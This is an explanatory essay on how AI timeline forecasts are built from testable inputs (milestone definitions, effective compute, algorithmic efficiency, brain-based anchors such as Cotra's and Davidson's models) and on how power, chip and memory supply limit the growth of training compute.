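# How AI timeline forecasts rest on technical mechanisms and bottlenecks that can be tested

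## What a timeline forecast claims and what it is built from

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of ability. That level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though forecasters define it differently. Some forecasts come from surveys of experts, others from comparisons with the human brain or from trends in computing power and test scores. People usually quote a forecast as a single year, but that year is the result of a calculation that includes claims about computing, test scores and the speed of research. People can check these claims well before the year comes.

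### The event and its conditions

A milestone is the event that a forecaster dates, and one headline year can cover several milestones. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, released *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title dates an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI at a quickening pace) to 2027. In the text, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive that year. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give AI that could automate all white-collar work, a more demanding milestone, only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

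Vaguer terms make the trouble worse. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* supposes that the AI of 2025 would take ten years to cause such a change and the AI of 2026 only one. The 2026 systems would then cause it first, though the 2025 systems could also have done so, and the definition doesn't settle which of them was transformative. Other people mean events outside the laboratory. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes the arrival of a capable system, its first effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

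Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on how the milestone is defined. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a 50% chance by 2047 under one definition and by 2116 under another, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, warned about this problem in its 2023 comparison of timeline models. The models defined their milestones differently, so a combined date mixes forecasts of slightly different things.

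Many forecasts are also conditional on a stated assumption. The November post assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded that they had been unclear about whether they were assuming this. Their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters had explicitly been assuming none. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

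A reader who treats such a date as an unconditional prediction will tend to expect the milestone too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and 10% with one. Somebody who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown should put the overall chance at 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%, which is slightly below even odds. It also matters whether the date marks when a system becomes feasible or when somebody builds it, and whether the forecaster assumes that no catastrophe comes first.

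### One year out of a spread of years

A forecast that names a single year normally summarizes a probability distribution, a spread of probability over the possible arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 10% in 2031, with 35% spread thinly over later decades and 10% on never. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2028. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have happened, falls in the middle of 2031. The average date is infinite or undefined because of the 10% on never. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains this problem with the average and guesses that most people who quote a number mean the median.

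So 2028 and 2031 can both be honest summaries of one opinion, and comparing one person's mode with another's median can suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes a similar mistake in several newspaper articles from early 2026. They compared the group's old modal year, from a scenario published in April 2025, with the output of a newer model run with every input at its median value. The forecasters had moved to later dates, but the articles measured the change by comparing two different statistics. The model's output at median inputs also sometimes differs considerably from its median forecast, which is the middle result when the group runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs.

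### Quantities that stand in for ability

To base a forecast on more than a hunch, a forecaster needs a measure that rises as AI approaches the milestone. One candidate is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Benchmark results can also be used to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong tend to be more clear-cut than everyday work, as Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so a rising score may overstate how much real work AI can do.

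Another candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute alone undercounts progress because researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means they need fewer operations to reach the same level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of this improvement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the training operations that later networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard benchmark. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

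That figure depends on when AlexNet's training stopped. The model was within 0.3 percentage points of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If training had stopped then, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) sets out the definition in general form. If an old method uses an amount of compute C, and a new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C), then f(C) is the gain. Effective compute puts the two kinds of progress together:

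effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Because the factors multiply, moderate gains in each make a large product. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute.

Effective compute is harder to determine than training compute because someone must first choose a measure of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. Different measures give different gains. The gain can also vary with scale, as the f(C) in the definition indicates. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a very small model and cuts it tenfold for an enormous one, so a single multiplier can't represent both. Progress may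 also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it produces new ones. The GATE model still uses effective compute, partly on the grounds that major AI laboratories plan with it. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were calling the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught", though they kept effective compute in their model.

### Five parts and a formula

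With a quantity chosen, a timeline forecast comes apart into five claims:

- what the milestone is;
- where the chosen quantity stands today;
- how high it must rise for the milestone to arrive;
- how fast it grows;
- what may change that rate, either feedback that speeds growth up or a bottleneck, an input or ability whose scarcity limits progress however much the others grow.

If the rate stays constant, the date follows from school algebra. After t years the quantity equals its present level times the yearly growth factor raised to the power t. Setting this equal to the required level and taking logarithms gives

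years remaining = log(required level / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

In an invented example, a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and training compute and algorithmic efficiency each double every year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 a year, so reaching the milestone takes log(1,000) / log(4) = 3 / 0.602, or almost exactly five years. Counting doublings is easier to do mentally. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and fourfold yearly growth means one doubling every six months, so ten doublings take five years.

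The formula also shows which mistakes are expensive.

| Change to the example | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| The milestone needs 10,000 times today's level | 6.6 |
| Growth is twofold a year | 10.0 |
| Growth falls to twofold a year after year three | 7.0 |
| Growth rises to eightfold a year after year three | 4.3 |

If growth is fourfold a year, a tenfold error in the required level shifts the forecast date by less than two years. Growth of only twofold a year would double the wait. Two people can therefore agree on nearly everything about present AI and still forecast dates many years apart.

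Forecasters disagree most about the last two rows of the table. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows because data or energy run short, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. AI Futures Project's model adjusts a simple trend for the same forces, downward for limits on chip production, investment, recruitment or energy and upward for automated research. Assumptions about the shape of the trend can affect the forecast more than everything else in it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that a single input to that model, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

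The August update from Lifland and colleagues contains a calculation close to the bare formula. It has three inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies today (the coding uplift), how long this benefit takes to double, and how large it must be before AI could replace a company's whole coding staff. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI adds nothing.

### What makes a part testable

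A claim in a forecast is testable if it names a measurable quantity, the value the forecast implies for it by a stated time, and a result that would count against the claim.

"AGI by 2030" specifies no quantity, commits its author to nothing before the deadline, and leaves people free to argue at the deadline about whether the systems of the day count as AGI. The invented example supports a more specific claim: measured against a named benchmark, the effective compute of the best available model will be about 16 times today's level in two years, and a reading below 8 times would count against the forecast. The threshold is 8 times because eightfold growth in two years is about 2.8 times a year, and at that rate the milestone would arrive 6.6 years after the starting date instead of five. A reading of 30 times would also count against the forecast, because it would bring the milestone forward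 by almost a year.

Benjamin Todd has made both sorts of claim. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, with figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In October 2026 he reviewed those figures in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) and found that AI had progressed faster than they projected, though it was still too early to judge the 2030 claim.

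A single missed prediction rarely refutes a forecast stated as a probability distribution. It should shift probability towards later or earlier dates, by an amount that depends on how unlikely the forecaster had said that result was.

Today's level and the rate of growth are much easier to test than the required level. The first two can be measured again every few months, but nobody observes the required level until the milestone arrives. Lifland and colleagues had earlier based their forecasts on time horizons. By August 2026 they considered it a huge weakness that no one knew which time horizon corresponds to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They came to prefer uplift because its required level is less uncertain, though they granted that time horizons are easier to measure. No quantity they considered had both an easily measured current level and a well-understood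 required level, so a forecaster has to choose which uncertainty to accept.

### Checking the parts or adopting the year

A reader who accepts a forecast's year without checking how it was derived is trusting the forecaster. That would be reasonable if some group had shown that it could predict the date of AGI reliably, but 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five types of expert and found none especially reliable. The reader can instead check whether the forecast's inputs are right and whether the date follows from them.

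Adopting only the year also discards information. Someone who has only "2030" can't tell whether a new measurement supports it and has to wait for the expert to announce a new year. Knowing the inputs makes it possible to follow a revision and dispute one part of it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed the changed inputs when the group moved its dates earlier in April 2026, including a doubling time cut from 5.5 months to 4 and a required time horizon cut from three years to one. A reader who accepts the faster doubling but thinks a one-year horizon is too short can restore the three years and recalculate the date.

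Forecasts that can be checked still depend on judgement. AI Futures Project says it based only some of the values in its model on data. It describes the rest as intuitive guesses and invites readers to replace them with their own.

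## Estimating how much computing AGI would need

Nobody can observe in advance how much computing AGI would need, so forecasters usually use the human brain as a stand-in, because it is the one system that certainly has general intelligence. They estimate how much computing a brain does, then predict that AGI will arrive at about the time AI developers can afford that much.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, all based their AGI forecasts on the number of operations a brain performs each second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing in about 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. AI Futures Project, which collected these dates, thinks they hold up well compared with what most people would have said at the time. That seems generous to Moravec, because 2010 passed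 without AGI and he had already used the same method to predict a date thirty years further off.

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Modern AI gets its program from training, which takes far more computing than running the trained system for a day. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore asked how much computing it would take to train a brain-sized system, whereas the earlier forecasters had asked how much it would take to run one.

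### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's milestone was transformative AI. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

She started by estimating how many operations a second would match the brain's work, then used that to set the size of the AI model. Such estimates are rough. A commenter on her later post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* uses 10¹⁴ operations a second.

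The next step is the training requirement:

training operations = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

Cotra estimated the number of data points using scaling laws, which are measured regularities connecting a model's size, training data and performance. She assumed that the data grows as the 0.8th power of the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network). The middle factor, which she called the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second, while a system learning to master a new skill might need hours.

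The length of the horizon greatly affects the estimate. With the commenter's 10¹⁴ operations a second and the 22 trillion data points that another commenter gives as the report's median, training needs about 2 × 10²⁷ operations for a one-second horizon. A three-hour horizon raises this about 10,000-fold, to about 2 × 10³¹. Cotra's own median horizon was several hours.

She also used other anchors. One was the computing a brain does over a human upbringing. Another was all the computing that nervous systems have done over evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a spread of possible requirements.

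The next step is to estimate how much compute developers can afford, which depends on their spending and the price of hardware. Cotra projected how much money the largest training run could cost in each future year. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and assumed that this number would double about every two and a half years. The last step is to account for algorithmic progress, which she assumed would halve the compute needed for a transformative model about every two and a half years.

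The milestone becomes affordable in the year when spending multiplied by operations per dollar reaches the required amount of computing. Because that amount is estimated as a range, the forecast gives a probability that the milestone is affordable by each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blogger's review of the report, gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Other accounts put the median at 2050.

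### Adding partial automation

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the speed of research until the milestone arrives. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) dropped this simplification. Davidson kept a brain-based requirement for AI that can do every task in the economy, set at 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms. He added a lower requirement for AI that can readily do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value. "Readily" means that an organization could profitably hand the task to AI and make the necessary changes within a year.

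Davidson called the ratio between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, the usual unit of compute), and his central estimate for it was 10,000. In his model, effective compute grows faster as AI crosses the gap, because AI does a growing share of hardware and software research and investors who see results put in more money. Growth starts at about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take ten years. Davidson expected it to take about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. With his settings, the model predicted full automation in 2040.

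Epoch's *GATE* extends the loop to the whole economy. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output goes into chips, data centres and research, which make further automation possible. GATE also lets a developer trade training compute for inference compute, the computing a trained model uses each time it does a task:

equivalent training compute = training compute × (increase in inference compute)^(1/m)

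Epoch takes m to be between 1 and 2. If m is 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations and allowed 100 times the usual inference computing can do what would otherwise take 10³¹ operations of training. A training requirement is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster also says how much computing the model may use on each task. However, most single techniques can shift only one or two factors of ten between training and inference, so running a small model for longer can replace only a limited amount of training.

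AI Futures Project reports that Epoch's GATE model gives a date of 2034 for AGI when its parameters are set to their medians. This date assumes that a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximize the value of consumption over time and, in the basic version, foresees the results perfectly. Actual investment could be lower because real investors are unsure of the returns and companies don't collect all the benefits of their research. GATE has optional settings for both.

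### What happened when people observed the inputs

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The *Two-year update* lists her reasons roughly in order of importance, beginning with her view that less capable AI would be enough. She had been imagining AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Work on AI also seemed learnable with short training horizons, so she gave more weight to computing requirements close to those of a scaled-up language model.

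A good part of the ten-year shift thus came from rethinking the milestone and the route to it, though some of her reasons came from data. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computing as her 2020 hardware price implied. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that error equals only about 21 months of growth.

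The error in the growth rate mattered much more. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's review of Davidson's model and reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch measured 10.7-fold growth. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they ignored the growing length of training runs. They also assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3-fold a year, while the measured rate was 3-fold. Because growth compounds, the shortfall should be measured on a logarithmic scale, where the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of it.

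Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecast. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, who found that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress because large groups of researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark such as image recognition, which nobody can yet do for a transformative task. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made her estimate less accurate, because even the unadjusted figure would have been too low.

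Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had objected that Cotra used single values for algorithmic efficiency and hardware prices instead of distributions. A realistic spread on those inputs would have raised the probability her model gave to early dates, which was below 10%.

The post *Takeoff speeds update* corrects two inputs in Davidson's model, the growth rate and the required level. It changes them first separately and then together, so readers can see how much each correction matters.

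| Growth in effective compute | Full automation needs 10³⁶ operations | Full automation needs 2 × 10³² |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5-fold a year (original) | 2040 | 2032 |
| About 12-fold a year (Epoch's data) | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The update then allows for slower growth in funding and the number of researchers, and gives a central estimate of about 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035. AI Futures Project likewise says that newer data moves the forecast from Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

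The new requirement depends on a guess, unlike the new growth rate, which comes from measurements. The update assumes that the AI of late 2024, trained with roughly 10²⁷ effective operations, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. It then applies Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective training operations, so getting from 2.5% to 100% would take about 200,000 times more. According to the post, the 2.5% figure is hard to ground in data, and anything from 1% to 10% is plausible.

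### Whether the brain is a valid anchor

The right-hand column of the table bases its requirement on what existing AI can do instead of on the brain. AI Futures Project has made a similar change and sets the required level in its model by extrapolating benchmark results. In the rerun of Davidson's model, keeping the brain-based figure while using the new growth rate delays full automation by about six years.

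One simple version of the brain anchor has already failed. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁴ operations a second their brain has done 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations and training GPT-4 roughly 3 × 10²⁵, and neither model was AGI. Matching a lifetime of brain computation therefore isn't sufficient with the methods developers have used, unless the brain does much more than 10¹⁴ operations a second. This doesn't refute Cotra, whose version of the lifetime anchor had a median of about 10²⁸ operations.

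Commenters on Cotra's update disagreed about why a brain might be a poor guide. One argued that a newborn brain resembles a network that evolution has already trained, so counting from birth leaves out most of the training. Another replied that the genome holds far too little information for this, and nearly everything in an adult brain must come from experience. A third pointed out that an animal can get more data only by living longer or having faster neurons, so evolution may have made up for the lack of data with a bigger brain. A network with plenty of data could then be much smaller.

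In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters rather than to the 0.8th power of that number. If an AGI model has to be as large as a brain, it now needs more data and therefore more compute, which moves the forecast date later. But developers can also use these laws to reach any given performance with less compute, which should move the date earlier. Which way a forecaster should move the date depends on whether they think brain size determines model size.

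The evolutionary anchor has a different problem, which Jennifer Lin raises in *Biological Anchors external review*. It gives an upper bound only if someone can specify a space of designs that contains one capable of AGI and is also practical to search, and nobody knows how to do that. The argument for the bound is that evolution produced general intelligence once, so a search using as much computing ought to produce it again, but this assumes there is such a space to search. Lin also questions whether the architectures of 2022 could reach AGI by scaling.

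Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected a change of approach too fundamental to model as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective finds that no such change had come by 2026, though Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier dates has held up better than Cotra's median. It is also less critical of the anchors than he was, finding that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and that using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

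The retrospective also says that Davidson's model, recalculated with Epoch's numbers, gives 2030 and so matches current opinion. This agreement between forecasts can't confirm the brain anchor, because the event they predict hasn't happened. METR's measurements also don't settle which training horizon was right, because they cover the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback during training. The retrospective treats the "seconds" anchor as ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than that, but a model trained with quick feedback might manage long tasks, which is close to what Cotra had come to expect in 2022.

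Davidson's version of the anchor can be tested before AGI arrives. He puts 20% automation at 10,000 times less than his 10³⁶, or about 10³² effective operations, and 1% automation a hundred times lower, at about 10³⁰. If the AI of 2024 could really do 1% or more of AI research with 10²⁷, his figure for 1% was too high by a factor of a thousand. His 10³⁶ could still be right if the last tasks are much harder than he assumed. Finding out whether it is requires good measurements of how much work AI can do at several levels of effective compute.

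### How people measure algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown's direct comparison with AlexNet only measures progress made after some system first had the ability being tested. They argued that earlier gains could be much larger, since methods older than AlexNet might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach the same score. They therefore thought their 44-fold figure might strongly understate progress.

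For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues instead used statistics to estimate how the performance of hundreds of past language models depended on size, data and date. They counted any improvement that size and data didn't explain as algorithmic progress. They found that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. Both methods share a weakness because anything the analyst measures badly ends up in the remainder. Whitfill (2025) argues that correcting for the link between compute and measured efficiency could cut the estimated gain about tenfold.

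Later estimates are further apart. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year, with a possible range of 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. In the same month a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimated catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that a leading model already has.

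These people are partly measuring different things. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models, which the leading developer can't do. The amount of improvement also depends on what counts as an algorithm and on the task, since methods for an easy task may have little room left to improve. One 2025 estimate equates the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with a tenfold increase in training compute. Ho and colleagues' figures stop too early to include that move.

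*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and his co-authors, found a more basic reason for the conflict. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time to measure each one's effect. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the improvements combined gave only 7.9-fold. Even after they added other people's estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total at small scale was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

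They then compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending these trends to training runs of the size common in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla rebalancing of data and model size multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, whose benefits both grow with scale, account for nearly nine-tenths of that total, measured logarithmically.

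The same series of models can therefore have two rates of progress, depending on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same improved kind of Transformer every year, using more compute each time. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

Ho and colleagues had looked for this effect by letting the benefit of newer methods change with scale, and the estimated change was close to zero. Their data covered models of many sizes, but later models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of date from that of scale. Gundlach's team controlled everything except the method, but their largest network had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure depends on the trend continuing far beyond that size.

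*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the scale effect and shows how it could change a forecast. Capability is usually modelled as algorithmic quality A times training compute T. The paper considers an extreme case in which capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 10 and A is 100, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows as well. But the paper also suggests that algorithms may favour large scale because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited larger scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that don't need more of it.

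The table applies the formula for years remaining to the conflicting estimates. It shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes at each rate, first with training compute held constant and then with it growing fourfold a year, which is a little below recent estimates.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years, compute constant | Years, compute growing fourfold |
|---|---|---|
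| None (bottom of Epoch's range) | never | 5.0 |
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 26 | 4.2 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and co-authors) | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 6-fold (Epoch's central estimate) | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold (MIRI researcher, low) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold (MIRI researcher, high) | 1.7 | 1.3 |

While compute keeps growing this fast, moving from Ho and colleagues' rate to Epoch's central one brings the date forward by only about seven months. If limits on chips, power or money stop that growth, the same change brings it forward by about two and a half years. Even the slower rate may then be too optimistic if Gundlach and his co-authors are right that much of the past gain in efficiency came from the growth in compute. The last two rows describe developers repeating what others have done, so they shouldn't be used to date a new ability at the frontier.

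## Chips, power, data and money as limits on growth

Training compute can't quadruple every year forever, because each larger training run needs more chips, electricity, data and money. If its growth slows, a thousandfold gain in effective compute will take much longer. To account for this in a forecast date, forecasters need to estimate how much of each input a run needs and when supply will fall short.

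Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four limits on growth would allow by 2030. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
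| Power at several US sites working together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays during training) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips, and left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

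The most direct test of this forecast is the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ requires a 400-fold increase, which takes 4.3 years at fourfold annual growth and 3.7 years at fivefold, so the forecast was on schedule to come true in 2029. This test is getting harder to apply, however, and the supply of inputs is easier to observe. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that outsiders have had little data on the training runs of closed models since early 2025.

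### Power

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the power needed in 2030 from a run that Meta had described publicly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips, each drawing about 1,700 watts with its share of cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Dividing 5,000 by 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 gives roughly 200 times Meta's power, or about 6 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor.)

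Later estimates are similar. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's April 2025 projection that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. In a joint paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

In 2024 the researchers thought sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts were likely by 2030. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts by spring 2026, so it reached the bottom of that range around four years early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, a site would reach 5 gigawatts in early 2028.

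The 2024 study also projected about 30 gigawatts for all AI data centres in the United States in 2030, which now looks low. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts, for example, would be 40% of the projected national total, though some of OpenAI's sites are abroad. The study also assumed that the largest company would have a third of the 30 gigawatts and could put 80% of its share, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run. This looks too generous, because Epoch AI has since described AI's power demand as split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the company gave one run a third of its power, the run would get only about 3.3 gigawatts. The forecast therefore depends on companies' willingness to interrupt other work as well as on the total power supply.

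Electricity is affordable, since the researchers expected power infrastructure to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, but connecting to it is slow. In 2024, new US power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and transformers could take two years to arrive. AI companies avoid some of these delays by renting sites where someone else has already secured power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five projects for Anthropic's expansion, totaling 1.43 gigawatts, in which the project developers provide power connections and permits.

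If connections become scarcer, the record for the largest site should rise more slowly. Epoch AI tracks that record in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It rose from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Planned sites in the same data would raise it from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months, with no new record for 15 months in between. That gap is mild evidence of a slowdown, because sites this large take up to two years to build and are visible in satellite images, though owners could still expand existing sites. Even at the slower pace, one site would have 20 million H100 equivalents in early 2030, about as many as a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs.

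### Chips and memory

Because developers share the world's AI chips, Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most about 20% of them. A training run needing 20 million H100 equivalents would therefore require about 100 million worldwide by 2030. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30 to 100% a year. The main obstacles were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor.

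By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world total would pass 100 million H100 equivalents in the second half of 2027, more than two years before the deadline. Better chips account for part of this growth. Broadcom shipped 65% more of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

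Growth of 2.5-fold is slower than the roughly sixfold rate of 2023, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowing since then. It is also slower than the fourfold growth in the forecast, and the leading developers have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. To illustrate how long this can last, Epoch AI starts them at 20% and assumes their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share then reaches about 80% within five years. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year instead, their share reaches that level in about three years, near the end of 2028. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's.

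The memory shortage has so far affected prices more than quantities. *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports the investment bank Jefferies' view that tight supply and the existence of only three manufacturers worldwide have given memory makers unusual power over prices. Yet the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips, meaning how much data they can move each second, was growing 4.1-fold a year in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Supply is still growing fast, but demand is growing faster. The resulting shortages can slow training because paying users compete with training runs for the same chips.

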